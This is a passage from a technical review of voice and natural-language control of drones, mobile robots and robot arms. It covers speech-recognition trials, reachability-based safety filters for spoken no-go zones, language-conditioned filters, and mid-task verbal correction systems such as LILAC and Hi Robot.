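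Voice did worse still in a simulated Black Hawk helicopter. In *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load* (Levulis, DeLucia and Kim, 2018), participants played the commander of two helicopters and three drones on the way to a landing zone. They used a touchscreen, voice commands or both to classify aerial photographs, watch for instrument warnings and answer the radio. They did better on every task with touch or the combination than with voice alone, and reported a lower workload and a better grasp of the situation.

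The helicopter participants already needed their voices for the radio, and Levulis and colleagues advise caution where users share communication channels. In the 2003 drone experiment, the participants' hands were busy instead. The results need not conflict, because the better channel in each case was the one that the other task left free. By the same reasoning, voice may suit a waiter carrying a full tray better than a nurse talking to a patient.

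### Drawing flight paths at NASA Langley

None of this is strong evidence about people who have never worked in a control station. In *Fly Like This*, Chandarana, Meszaros and colleagues (2017), a team from NASA's Langley Research Center and two universities, tested drone flight-planning methods meant for scientists who want to collect air samples but have no pilot training. Each of 27 employees of a research centre built three flight paths of three segments, using a library of 12 shapes such as Right, Backward-Left and Spiral. Everyone used a mouse and a drop-down menu. In addition, 14 people named the shapes aloud and the other 13 traced them with a hand above a sensor.

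| Segments correct, average | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 97.6% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Speech | 95.2% | 69.0% | 92.9% |
| Gesture | 87.2% | 71.8% | 64.1% |

On paths A and C, speech performed nearly as well as the mouse. The percentages correspond to 18 wrong segments with speech, 13 of them on path B.

Meszaros, Chandarana and colleagues (2017), in *Speech-based Natural Language Interface for UAV Trajectory Generation*, traced most of these to one word. Path B included a diagonal segment whose name began with "backward", and people often said "back" or "backwards" instead, even though they had practised the correct word and had a printed list of the shapes beside them. A frightened person who shouts "whoa" at a robot that recognises only "stop" faces a more serious version of the same problem. If people forget the exact word in a quiet room with the list in front of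 them, they will probably forget it in an emergency.

The mouse was also the fastest, by a statistically significant margin. Chandarana and colleagues show the average times only as bars on a chart and describe the other channels as "only slightly slower". *Evolution of Language-Guided Control in UAV Systems* (2026), a retrospective on the WS-DL research group's blog, calls the margin on the same chart relatively large.

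Parts of the set-up put speech and gesture at a disadvantage. The drop-down menu had a single level, so a spoken word replaced only one selection. The gesture sensor recorded the hand for three seconds each time, however quickly the person moved. The program also displayed each chosen shape for three seconds before continuing, with both mouse and speech. Participants mistook this delay for a fault, and it bothered them more when they were speaking.

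Meszaros and colleagues report a success rate of 90.5% for both speech and mouse and conclude that speech can be as effective, but this is hard to accept. By their own count, ten of the 14 people made a mistake with speech and two with the mouse. The percentages in the table above average about 86% for speech and 99% for the mouse. They also treat the lack of statistically significant differences as evidence that the two worked equally well, but a trial with 14 people can easily miss a real difference.

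The findings on workload and training are more encouraging for speech. On scales from 0 to 10, participants rated its mental demand at 2.5 and its frustration at 3.3. The mouse generally got lower ratings, but the ratings for speech are still low for an unfamiliar control. Participants practised for a little over two minutes on average, although they could have taken ten, and only one of the 14 had ever flown a drone. So non-experts can quickly learn a short list of spoken commands, at least well enough to use them without pressure.

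The Langley team did not see speech as a complete replacement for the other channels. A radius or a height is easy to say but hard to show with a hand, while a gesture can convey a complicated shape that has no obvious name. Chandarana and colleagues later built an interface that uses gestures for the general shape and speech for further geometric detail.

### Accents and noise

Some of the Langley participants were not native English speakers, and they said that pronouncing every word with an accurate English accent added considerably to their workload. Meszaros and colleagues do not give separate error rates for them, so it is unclear how many more of their commands failed.

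Native pronunciation did not guarantee success either. Many participants spoke with exaggerated care because they expected the machine to understand them badly. This made their words harder to recognise, because the recogniser was trained on everyday speech. The habit is worrying in a safety control, since someone whose first "stop" has no effect is likely to repeat it more loudly and distinctly, which could make such a recogniser less likely to understand it.

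AESOP's designers dealt with accents by recording each surgeon beforehand. This is reasonable for a machine with a few regular users, but it doesn't help a restaurant guest or a visitor who has never spoken to the robot.

Noise can also limit voice control, but most of these trials provide little evidence about it. The Langley participants wore headset microphones in a room with little background noise. *Multimodal Speech and Visual Gesture Control Interface Technique* (Abioye, 2019), a doctoral thesis on controlling small multirotor drones, puts the practical limit for speech at about 75 decibels of background noise, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner. A drone's own rotors or a crowded restaurant can reach that level. The exact limit depends on the recogniser and on how close the microphone is to the speaker's mouth. A headset raises the limit, but then only the person wearing it can correct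 the robot by voice.

### What better speech recognition can change

The AESOP error counts are the most dated of these results. AESOP had to learn 23 words from each surgeon and still made about five mistakes in a run of a minute and a half, so its results are a poor guide to a recogniser from 2026. Designers can also easily fix the trouble with "backward" by adding "back" and "backwards" to the list, or they can drop the list. WS-DL describes a 2026 system by Ramos-Silva and Burke that lets large language models from several companies control a drone. The operator can state a goal without using exact words and leave the flight path to the software, but the model may misinterpret the request.

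Speech is probably already faster than typing for entering whole sentences, at least on a phone. Meszaros and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Ruan and colleagues in which speech was three times as fast as typing on mobile devices, in both English and Mandarin. This speed matters for corrections in a person's own words, which are much longer than "left" or "stop".

The delay that Basha and colleagues found comes partly from processing time, which faster software can shorten, and partly from the wording of the commands. All six began with "Move", so the recogniser could not distinguish "Move-Left" from "Move-Right" until the speaker was halfway through. Dropping "Move" would save a fraction of a second on every command, but it might cause more false alarms when somebody says "left" in conversation.

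Better speech recognition will not remove the other limits of voice control. A spoken direction takes time to say, and a person can say only one thing at a time, so the helicopter commander would still have to stop talking on the radio to give the drone an order. Free language can add an amount, as in the corrections to robot arms described later, but someone guiding a tool by eye may need to change that amount several times a second.

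## Turning a sentence into a no-go zone for a mobile robot

Steering a camera or a drone takes a stream of short commands, which helps explain why speech did worse than hand controls in most of the trials above. A rule such as "don't drive over the rug" takes only one sentence, and the robot then follows it for as long as it applies. The software has the harder job of working out which patch of floor the person means and keeping the robot off it.

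The coffee example was based on a system built by Santos and colleagues, which does this for wheeled robots. It combines a VLM with a safety filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory for calculating which situations a machine can no longer escape.

### From the camera picture to the floor

The robot starts with a map of walls and furniture, and the obstacles marked on it form the initial failure set. OWLv2, a VLM, searches the camera image for what the person described. It has no fixed list of object names, so it can search for "caution tape" or a "free weights area" as easily as for a chair.

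When the software projects the VLM's box onto the floor, it ignores pixels beyond a set distance, because a box around a distant object also takes in free floor near it. The zone therefore grows piece by piece as the robot approaches, and each piece joins the failure set:

new failure set = old failure set ∪ projected boxes

The detector receives all the sentences so far along with each new picture, so someone who has mentioned the rug doesn't have to mention it again when the robot turns a corner and first sees it.

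### States from which it is too late

A robot can be outside a forbidden zone and still be unable to avoid it. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the usual reasons: the robot is going too fast, is facing the wrong way or is too close to something that moves.

A robot that slows down at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At 1 metre per second and a braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre. If the robot is 80 centimetres from a puddle of coffee at that speed and can't turn, it will enter the puddle even if it starts braking immediately.

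Reachability analysis therefore works with two sets of states. A state includes everything that matters for the robot's motion, such as position, heading and speed. The failure set contains the states that the person has forbidden. The larger backward reachable tube contains every state from which even the best steering can't guarantee that the robot stays out of the failure set. All states outside the tube are safe.

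To find the tube, the software calculates a value function, *V*, from a simpler function, *g*, which gives the robot's distance to the failure set and is negative inside it. *V* is the smallest value *g* will reach from the robot's present state if the robot steers as well as possible and any disturbance, such as wheel slip, is as bad as possible. If *V* is negative, the robot is no longer guaranteed to avoid the failure set.

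For a robot that drives straight at a zone and can only brake, with no disturbance, the value function has a short formula:

*V* = distance to the zone − *v*²/2*a*

| Distance | Speed | Braking distance | *V* | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 1 m | 0.5 m | Lets the policy drive |
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 m | 0 | Brakes fully |
| 0.8 m | 1 m/s | 1 m | −0.2 m | Brakes, but the robot enters by 20 cm |
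| 0.8 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.55 m | Lets the policy drive |

At 80 centimetres, the faster robot can no longer stop in time, while the slower one can stop with room to spare. A rule based only on distance would treat them the same.

### The inequality and the switching rule

Most robots also turn, so no short formula gives *V*, and a computer has to find it numerically. It looks for the function that satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Once the calculation has settled, this reads:

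min { best achievable rate of change of *V*, *g* − *V* } = 0

The smaller of the two terms has to be zero, so neither can be negative. Since *g* − *V* can't be negative, *V* is never larger than the present distance, as expected, because *V* is the smallest distance on the whole route, which includes the present position. Since the best achievable rate of change can't be negative, the robot always has some action that stops *V* from falling, even under the worst disturbance.

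The braking formula passes this test. Under full braking, the distance to the zone and the braking distance both shrink by *v* metres per second, so *V* stays constant and the first term is zero. The second term is *v*²/2*a*, which is never negative. If the robot at 1.5 metres keeps going at 1 metre per second instead of braking, *V* falls from 0.5 to zero in half a second, which is the last moment at which full braking still works.

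While the robot is in the safe set, the filter passes on the policy's command unchanged. At the edge of that set, it replaces the command with the action that raises *V* most, or lets it fall least, under the worst disturbance. The policy can be anything from a simple planner to a neural network, because the filter needs only the robot's state and a model of how it moves. Santos and colleagues set the filter to override the policy slightly before *V* reaches zero, to allow for delays in the network and the motors.

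The robot model had no braking distance, because the software set the speed directly. The simulated robot could drive at between 0.1 and 1 metre per second and turn at up to 1 radian (57 degrees) per second, and the calculation allowed for a drift of 0.1 metres per second in each direction. By a rough estimate, such a robot needs about a quarter of a metre to turn away from a long straight edge in the worst case. So the strip around each zone where the robot could no longer avoid entering was narrow, and most of the danger came from the time the software needed to take the zone into account.

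### Why the old solution is a good starting point

The computer has to find *V* for every combination of position and heading. If the two position coordinates and the heading are each divided into 100 steps, there are a million values to find. Adding speed as a fourth quantity, also with 100 steps, raises that to 100 million. The computer recalculates these values repeatedly until they stop changing.

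A new sentence usually affects only a small part of the floor, so the software can start from the previous *V* instead of from *g*, which is called warm-starting. Values far from the new zone are already correct. Those inside it are now too high, so the inequality lowers them, and the change spreads outwards until it no longer alters any values.

Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, measured how much time this can save. Their simulated robot explored an unfamiliar space with a camera and updated its safe set as it went. With one of their two planners, a full calculation took 45.7 seconds on average, and a warm start took 26.3 seconds. Also updating only the states that had changed and their neighbours reduced the average to 0.6 seconds.

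That robot could safely wait for an update because it treated all floor it had not yet seen as forbidden. The known free space could only grow, so an outdated safe set merely made the robot too cautious. A spoken no-go zone instead removes floor that the old safe set allowed, so the robot is at risk until the update has finished.

A half-finished update doesn't remove this risk. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that when the forbidden set grows, a warm start ends at exactly the right answer. But their proof shows that the values approach this answer from above, so every intermediate result still underestimates the danger. The time saved can also be small. In their example with a growing set, a warm start took 6.0 seconds and a fresh calculation took 6.4.

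### Four methods in simulation and three on a real robot

Santos and colleagues tested the separate effects of the sentence and the filter by trying every combination of the two. One simulated scene was a living room with a mat and weights in the corner, with the instruction "Avoid the free weights area". The other was a hallway with an expensive rug. They then used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a real room with an area marked off by caution tape. They gave each instruction at the start of the run.

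| Uses the sentence | Has a safety filter | Home gym | Hallway | LoCoBot and caution tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Crossed the exercise area | Crossed the rug | Crossed the taped area, reached the goal in 17.6 s |
| No | Yes | Crossed the exercise area | Crossed the rug | Not tested |
| Yes | No | Collided | Slowed down, then crossed the rug | Avoided the tape but hit an obstacle |
| Yes | Yes | Respected every constraint | Respected every constraint | Respected every constraint, reached the goal in 26.2 s |

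Only the filter that used the sentence satisfied every constraint. On the LoCoBot, the detour made the journey about 48% longer, which is worthwhile if the tape marks a hole in the floor.

The filter without the sentence let the robot drive over the rug, which its map showed as free floor. More surprisingly, the planner that had the sentence but no filter failed in all three places, even though it heavily penalised entering the zone. It chose among randomly sampled motions and often found no way through when the free passage was narrow.

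A better planner might have narrowed the gap. The later paper *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a planner that recalculates the shortest route around all known zones twice a second. Such a planner probably wouldn't have got stuck beside the rug, though it still wouldn't account for how quickly the robot can turn.

In the hallway, Santos and colleagues' filter was in control for 62% of the journey. This suggests that the policy and the filter conflicted for most of the way, which is undesirable in routine driving. The evidence is also thin, because they used one fixed start and goal in each scene and recorded only whether each method kept to the constraints, not how often it did so over many runs.

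### How the wording changes the zone

Santos and colleagues tried four descriptions in each simulated scene and compared the resulting zone with the true one. They used two measures:

area ratio = area of the inferred zone ÷ area of the true zone

overlap = area that both zones share ÷ area that either zone covers

In the home gym, the ratio ranged from 0.83 for "floormat and weights" to 4.04 for "exercise station", with "free weights area" and "workout room" in between. In the hallway, it stayed close to 1 for "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" and "rug in the hallway".

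The likely reason is that all four hallway phrases name one object with a clear outline, while "exercise station" names a place, which has no edge that a detector can find in a picture. People often warn each other about places, as in "stay out of the play area", so this weakness could matter a good deal in a home.

A zone four times too large is a nuisance and may block the only route, but it keeps the robot off the mat. A zone with an area ratio of 0.83 leaves at least 17% of the exercise area unprotected, even though it came from the most precise phrase. The area ratio can also be close to 1 when the zone is in the wrong place, so the overlap matters too. The overlap was fairly low in both scenes, mainly because the software ignored distant pixels and so left out the far parts of each zone. Santos and colleagues found that this omission made little difference to the driving, which depends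 mostly on what is near the robot.

Feng and colleagues later ran the same zone detection in other simulated scenes, with their own filter in place of the original. They gave four instructions to keep out of an area, such as "Avoid rugs", and ran each five times. In 45% of these runs, the zones were so large that the robot did not reach its goal in time. With their own detection method, which traces the outline of an object instead of drawing a box around it, this happened in 5% of runs.

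Even with its oversized zones, the older detection kept the robot within the rules in only 70% of runs, compared with 100% for the newer one. In the original experiments, the robot never broke the rules with the older detection. The change of filter may explain part of the difference, but it seems more likely that three scenes were too few to show how often the detection fails.

The researchers also wrote all the sentences. Those in the wording test followed two templates, "Avoid the X" and "Don't drive over the X", which name the forbidden object explicitly. Somebody who sees a robot heading for the rug may well say "no, not there" or "mind my grandmother's carpet". The first names no object for the detector to find, and the second may cause it to search for a grandmother instead of a carpet.

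### How early the warning has to come

In the home gym, Santos and colleagues also varied the timing of the instruction "Avoid the floor mat and weights", giving it 6, 9 or 12 seconds after the start. With the filter, the robot avoided the area when the instruction came at 6 or 9 seconds, but 12 seconds was too late. Without the filter, 9 seconds was already too late for the planner, because the robot slowed down but couldn't turn fast enough.

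The warning distance is the distance that the robot covers before the filter knows about the zone, plus the distance it needs to stop:

warning distance = *v* × delay + *v*²/2*a*

For the braking robot at 1 metre per second, the 3-second filter update adds up to 3 metres to the 1 metre of braking, so the person has to finish the sentence while the robot is still 4 metres from the puddle. The sentence takes about two seconds to say, so they have to start speaking when the robot is 6 metres away, or earlier to allow time for recognising speech or finding the object in the picture. At half a metre per second, the 6 metres falls to about 2.75, because the robot travels less far both during the delays and while braking.

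A robot could avoid most of this by stopping as soon as it detects a correction and working out the zone while it stands still. It would then need little more than a metre to stop. It would also stop for many remarks that were not corrections, so a designer might prefer that it slow to a crawl instead. Either way, saying "stop" before giving the correction would work better for the person than giving the correction alone.

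### What the guarantee covers

Santos and colleagues attribute the robot's success to "strong safety guarantees", but the guarantee that reachability provides is conditional. If the robot starts in the safe set, moves as the model describes and meets no disturbance larger than the assumed one, the filter will keep it out of the failure set stored in the computer's memory. That set may not match the real rug, which is what the person cares about.

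The filter treats any part of the rug that the detector missed as ordinary floor, so the robot may drive over it without warning. The mathematics also assumes that the robot knows exactly where it is. Bajcsy and colleagues state that their proof requires perfect sensing within the sensor's range, but a VLM that reads a sentence is much less reliable than a laser that measures the distance to a wall. Kim and colleagues' survey treats this kind of wrong grounding as a separate source of danger, because a robot can carry out a mistaken interpretation flawlessly.

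The best defence would be a known error rate for the detector, which Santos and colleagues name as future work. The guarantee would then become a probability. If the detector covered the whole zone 95% of the time, the guarantee for the whole system could be no higher than 95%, however rigorous the filter was.

The method has no way to remove a zone, so a wrongly placed box stays forbidden. In a small flat, enough false detections could leave the robot with nowhere to go.

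Reachability itself allows a no-go zone to be withdrawn. When the forbidden set shrinks, the old filter remains safe, if overcautious, so the robot can keep driving while the software recalculates. But a warm start is less useful here than when a zone is added. Herbert and colleagues could guarantee only that the warm-started result errs on the side of caution, and in their example it took 9.3 seconds, compared with 6.0 for a fresh calculation. Removing a zone is therefore slower than adding one, but much less urgent.

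*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a less permanent way to record zones. In that system, a VLM identifies the safe and unsafe parts of the camera picture, and the software projects both onto a grid on the floor. For each cell, it estimates the probability of safety as a share:

probability of safety = safe points ÷ (safe points + unsafe points)

The robot may enter a cell only if the cell's share of safe points reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a cell with 7 safe points out of 10 would be closed, and one with 9 would be open. If the counts build up over several pictures, many correct readings can outweigh a single false one, which is impossible when the software only adds zones. The share isn't a true probability, though, since a VLM that misreads a shiny floor once will probably misread it in the next picture too.

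### Drawing the zone instead

People have been able to mark no-go zones without language for years. Sprute (2020) reviewed the existing methods in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace* and chose sketching on the robot's own map as the baseline for new ones. Tracing the border on the floor with a laser pointer for the robot to follow brought no significant improvement over sketching. Augmented reality, which displays the border over a view of the real room, did better than sketching on most criteria.

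All these methods take longer for a longer border, because the user has to define each part of it, whereas a sentence takes the same time whatever the size of the area. Untrained users are also slower with these methods. In an earlier test of the laser pointer, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017), in *This Far, No Further*, found that a group of participants took 33 seconds longer than a single user had and were less accurate. They attributed the difference to practice.

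The maps robots make can also be hard to read. *Sketched Floor plans versus SLAM maps* (2016) gives the example of a long narrow room that appears on the map in the shape of a C. Anyone marking the far end of that room has to straighten it out in their head first. The paper proposes letting people draw the zone on an ordinary floor plan, which the software matches to the robot's map.

Drawing still has a large advantage because the user sees the zone before it takes effect. Drawing on a map also works for places the camera can't see, such as a bedroom the robot should never enter, and for borders that don't follow a visible object.

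None of these studies compared drawing with a sentence, so we don't know how many seconds a sentence saves or how many errors it adds. The two are easy to combine. A sentence could create the zone at once, and the robot could then show it on a phone so that the user can move an edge or delete the zone, which would also provide the missing way to withdraw it. A sentence is the only one of these methods with much chance of being quick enough for a spill in the robot's path, but a permanent rule about the bedroom is worth spending a minute on the map.

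### Filters that accept new rules during use

Since 2025, several teams have tried to avoid the wait for a new calculation. One approach is to train a filter in advance for many possible constraints, so the user only has to select one. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user shows the robot an image of what must not happen, such as sweets lying in a certain part of a table, and the filter keeps the robot away from similar situations.

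The filter works inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera will see after each action. During training, the software picks random images from the robot's past experience and learns to avoid each one. A second network learns to score how similar two scenes are in ways that matter for safety. The failure set is all scenes whose similarity to the user's image exceeds a threshold.

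The threshold sets the size of the forbidden zone, and Agrawal and colleagues choose it using conformal prediction, a statistical method. They take pairs of scenes that a person has labelled as alike, calculate the similarity of each pair and choose a threshold that at least 90% of such pairs would pass, or 99% for a more cautious robot. In a driving simulation, they requested zones with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, slightly more than the requested radius in each case.

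The statistical guarantee covers only the similarity score, not the learned filter. In the driving simulation, the car started from positions where a safe way out existed, and it stayed safe in 92% of runs. A filter trained for one fixed zone managed 91%, so the added flexibility did not reduce safety, but neither rate is close to 100%. On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, the filter let the objects come too close less than 2% of the time. The filter can handle only images like those in its training data, and it is hard to collect images of hazards that have not happened yet, such as a coffee spill.

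Feng and colleagues also used natural-language instructions but replaced the filter. A language model turns each instruction into a short form with fields for the object, the minimum distance and the maximum speed. The robot can therefore obey "go slowly near the coffee", which the system of Santos and colleagues could not represent. At each step, the filter simulates a set of possible movements a short way ahead and overrides the policy if its movement comes too close to breaking a rule. This takes 2 to 10 milliseconds and does not require recalculating a value function.

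| Kind of instruction | Example | Rule respected | Rule respected and goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a distance | "Maintain 0.25 m margin from cars" | 100% | 80% |
| Limit the speed | "Move slower around the bed" | 93% | 90% |
| Several rules at once | "Avoid table + move slowly on carpet" | 93% | 73% |
| Vague warning | "Be extra careful near stairs" | 100% | 60% |

The language model also outputs a clarifying question when it is uncertain. In 60 attempts, it produced the correct form 52 times and a clarifying question the other eight, so it never silently adopted a wrong rule. This is reassuring, but answering a question takes time, and the robot keeps moving unless someone has told it to wait. Each instruction has its own map, so deleting one rule would leave the others unchanged.

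The filter gives up the formal guarantee. It looks only a short way ahead and tries a limited number of movements, so it can miss a safe one. Feng and colleagues accept this because a slow wheeled robot can nearly always stop within a few steps. They also gave every instruction at the start of the run, so it is unclear how the system handles a warning given later.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, went further and trained a single filter that takes the sentence itself as input, along with the camera images. They tested it on simulated robot arms. In a task where the arm moved a block past objects such as a wine bottle, it hit an object it had been told to avoid in 76% of runs without the filter and 46% with it. The filter also reduced the share of runs in which the arm finished the task from 100% to 40%. The collision rate was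 still 46% when they gave the filter the exact position of every object, so poor vision can't be the main cause in this task; the filter had not learned to avoid collisions well enough.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested how well eleven VLMs could judge from pictures whether the robot had already disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. The most accurate model overall detected 56% of the violations, and several others detected almost none because they classified nearly every picture as safe. A designer would be unwise to let a VLM alone decide when the filter should act, although newer models may do better, and judging an accident is a different task from drawing a box around a rug.

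Derajić offers a way to make reachability fast and keep part of its guarantee. A neural network trained on finished solutions estimates the value function for whatever obstacles the robot currently detects, quickly enough to run while it drives. The network doesn't learn *V* directly. It learns only how much to subtract from the distance, and this amount can never be negative:

*V* = *g* − correction

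In the braking example, the correction is the braking distance, *v*²/2*a*. If the network gets it wrong, the robot may brake too late, but *V* can never be positive inside a detected obstacle, so the filter will never treat the obstacle as safe. Derajić tested this on ground and flying robots with obstacles their sensors had found, not with zones from a sentence. A spoken zone could probably enter the calculation in the same way, which would remove most of the three-second wait and leave the VLM's reading of the sentence as the least reliable step.

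## Correcting a robot arm by voice in the middle of a task

Corrections to a robot arm are often about the movement itself, whereas most rules for a wheeled robot concern places, so software can turn them into zones on a floor plan. Someone watching an arm carry a book to a shelf at the wrong angle might say "tilt down a little". The software has to turn those words into a direction and an amount while the arm is holding the book.

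Later research still builds on two systems that let a person correct a robot arm by voice in the middle of a task. LILAC (2023) uses the person's words to change what a joystick does, while Yell At Your Robot (2024) uses them to replace the command that the robot's own software would have issued next.

### How LILAC turns words into arm motion

A robot arm's hand can move along three axes and turn about three more, but a joystick has only two. People who steer an assistive arm from a wheelchair therefore have to keep switching modes. The stick might control forward and sideways movement in one mode, then height and roll in the next.

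In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) instead used language to choose which movements the joystick controls. Their system, LILAC, builds on an earlier one, LILA, which did this once per task. The user said "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", and the model mapped the joystick to movements that suited the task. If the book reached the shelf slightly crooked, the user could not straighten it with either axis of the joystick. With LILAC, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and pushing the joystick left then tilts the hand.

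The model works like this:

1. A state encoder turns the arm's joint angles, the hand's position and angle, and the positions of the objects into a list of 128 numbers.
2. A language encoder turns the latest sentence into another list of numbers.
3. A gate, α, controls how much the scene matters. It is 1 for a sentence like "towards the blue marker" and 0 for one like "to the left". The model computes α × scene + (1 − α) × default, so at 0 a fixed set of learned numbers takes the place of the scene.
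4. The model combines the results and outputs two basis vectors. Each one is a direction in the six-dimensional space of hand movements.
5. The software multiplies the basis vectors by the joystick input:

movement = sideways push × first basis vector + forward push × second basis vector

After "tilt down", for example, the first vector might change only the hand's tilt and the second only its height. Pushing the stick halfway to the left would then tilt the hand at half speed without raising or lowering it.

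If the user lets go of the stick, both pushes in this formula are zero, so the arm doesn't move, whatever the sentence was. The software also makes the basis vectors perpendicular and one unit long, so the size of the movement depends only on how far the user pushes. A misread sentence can send the arm the wrong way, but it can't start the arm or make it go faster than the user asked. The drawback is that the user needs a free hand for the joystick.

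Cui and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to set the gate. The gate let them teach "to the left" with one demonstration instead of many with the arm and the objects in different positions. But when the gate is at 0, the model does not account for the table under the hand, so the user has to watch out for it.

### Removing a correction and matching new phrases

LILAC keeps the user's corrections in a stack. Each new sentence goes on top, and only the top sentence determines what the joystick does. Once the book is level, the user presses a button to remove the latest correction, and the joystick goes back to moving the book towards the shelf. The button doesn't reverse any movement the arm has already made. Saying "undo that" or "no, the other way" doesn't work either, because LILAC interprets each sentence without reference to the previous ones.

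Small changes in wording can make a neural network behave quite differently, which Cui and colleagues recognise as a safety issue for users. LILAC therefore replaces each new sentence with the closest match in its training data. "Tip it down a touch" would probably become "tilt down". In effect, this turns free language into a list of fixed commands that users don't have to memorise. It might have helped the participants in the NASA trial who said "back" instead of "backward".

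The weakness is that the system always finds a closest match, even when no known phrase fits. If a user shouted "mind the glass", the system would select the most similar known phrase, which could steer the hand towards the glass.

### Twelve students at a desk

Cui and colleagues tested LILAC with 12 university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before. The five tasks were throwing away a crumpled piece of paper, putting a pen in a tin, opening a drawer by a small knob, sliding a book into a shelf with a few millimetres to spare, and watering a plant with marbles instead of water. Each student did three of the tasks, twice each with LILAC, the older LILA, and a policy that carried out the instruction by itself. All three methods learned from the same demonstrations, 50 of whole tasks plus less than two hours of corrections.

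LILAC had the highest average success rate at every stage: reaching the object, grasping it, moving it and finishing the task. Its lead was statistically significant at every stage except reaching. Cui and colleagues show the rates only as bars on a chart. The students also rated the three methods on seven-point scales, and LILAC did significantly better on six of the seven questions, including ease of use and willingness to use it again.

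LILAC outperformed both the autonomous policy and LILA. The autonomous policy was a weak baseline, since such policies usually need far more than 50 demonstrations. LILA is a fairer comparison because it differs from LILAC mainly in lacking corrections.

Some students soon stopped using the joystick's original mapping and did most of the task through corrections, moving the arm along one axis at a time. This is close to the mode switching that LILAC was supposed to replace. The words "tilt" and "rotate" also caused confusion, because some students gave directions from their own point of view and others from the robot's. A person facing an arm could easily make this mistake in a hurry, and the arm would turn the wrong way.

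### Yell At Your Robot

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does not use a joystick. Two policies control its two-armed robot. Every four seconds, a high-level policy takes in the camera images and outputs a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the command and the images into joint movements.

To intervene, a person says "stop" or "pardon" and then gives the correction, which goes straight to the low-level policy in place of the high-level policy's command. Saying "stop" first would also have helped with the wheeled robot that kept driving while its software computed a new zone.

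The system also saves the correction with the camera images from that moment and the two seconds before it, to allow for the person's reaction time. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on these recordings and the original data, leaving the low-level policy unchanged. The high-level policy then issues commands such as "open the gripper wider" by itself.

The robot's three tasks were to pack a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, make trail mix by scooping ingredients into a bag, and wipe sticky gummy bears off a plate. Shi and colleagues ran each method 20 times per task.

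| Task | Success before corrections, by stage | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, with nobody speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 65% for one item, 20% for two, 0% for three | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Making trail mix | 55% for one ingredient, 35% for two, 20% for three | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 85% for picking up plate and sponge, 60% of gummy bears removed | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

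The headline result is a gain of 20 percentage points from language corrections. Each rate was measured over 20 runs, so it is imprecise. A measured rate of 45%, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 68%. But all the measured changes were improvements, and retraining needed little new data. For the bag task, the corrections contained about 5% as many recorded movements as the original data set.

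Shi and colleagues stress that the low-level policy limits how well the robot performs. Even when a person chose the commands, the robot often failed, and it did only slightly better than the retrained robot did on its own. If the low-level policy can't carry out "move a bit to the left", saying it more clearly doesn't help. Retraining doesn't help either, because it changes which commands the high-level policy issues, not how the low-level policy carries them out.

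The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, but operators from this group had also recorded the demonstrations, describing each movement aloud as they guided the arms. A new owner would probably know much less about which words the robot responds to.

### Remarks that aren't commands

People often correct each other without giving a command. "That's not trash" doesn't specify a movement, and it makes sense only to someone who can see what the robot is holding. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) handles such remarks by using a VLM as the high-level policy and a VLA as the low-level one. The VLM issues a new command to the VLA every second, or immediately when the user says or types something. In one test, a robot clearing a table picked up a bowl, then put it back down when the user said "that's not trash".

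To train the VLM, the researchers took recordings of the robot at work and had another model generate remarks that a person might have made just before each movement. This gave them a wide variety of corrections without anyone having to say them. The robot can also answer aloud to confirm or ask for clarification.

The tests covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 runs per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged how many of the high-level commands fitted both the user's request and the scene. Hi Robot scored over 40% higher on average than a version that used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to choose the commands. That margin is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A VLA with no high-level model did not react to live remarks at all, and this result may stay relevant for longer.

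The main limitation had also changed since Yell At Your Robot. When an expert typed the commands for Hi Robot's low-level policy, the policy carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining errors came from interpreting the user and the scene.

After a remark such as "leave it alone", the user signals to Hi Robot when it may return to its earlier task. This resembles the reset on an emergency stop and seems a sensible default, because a robot that resumed by itself after a few seconds might reach for the same object again.

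### When rewording makes things worse

A VLA's response to a sentence is hard to predict. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot arm succeeded in 57% of runs when told to put a green cube in the blue basket and a red cube in the orange one, but in 7% when told to put the cubes "in similar color baskets". The second wording is vaguer, but most people would still get it right.

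Some policies react to the presence of feedback but not to its content. *RoboThink* (2026) tests how one policy changes its planned movement when somebody adds feedback, such as a description of which way the arm is drifting. The opposite feedback moved the arm in the same direction. A person can't correct a robot that treats "left" and "right" alike, and a quick demonstration might not reveal the problem, because the arm still moves when the person speaks.

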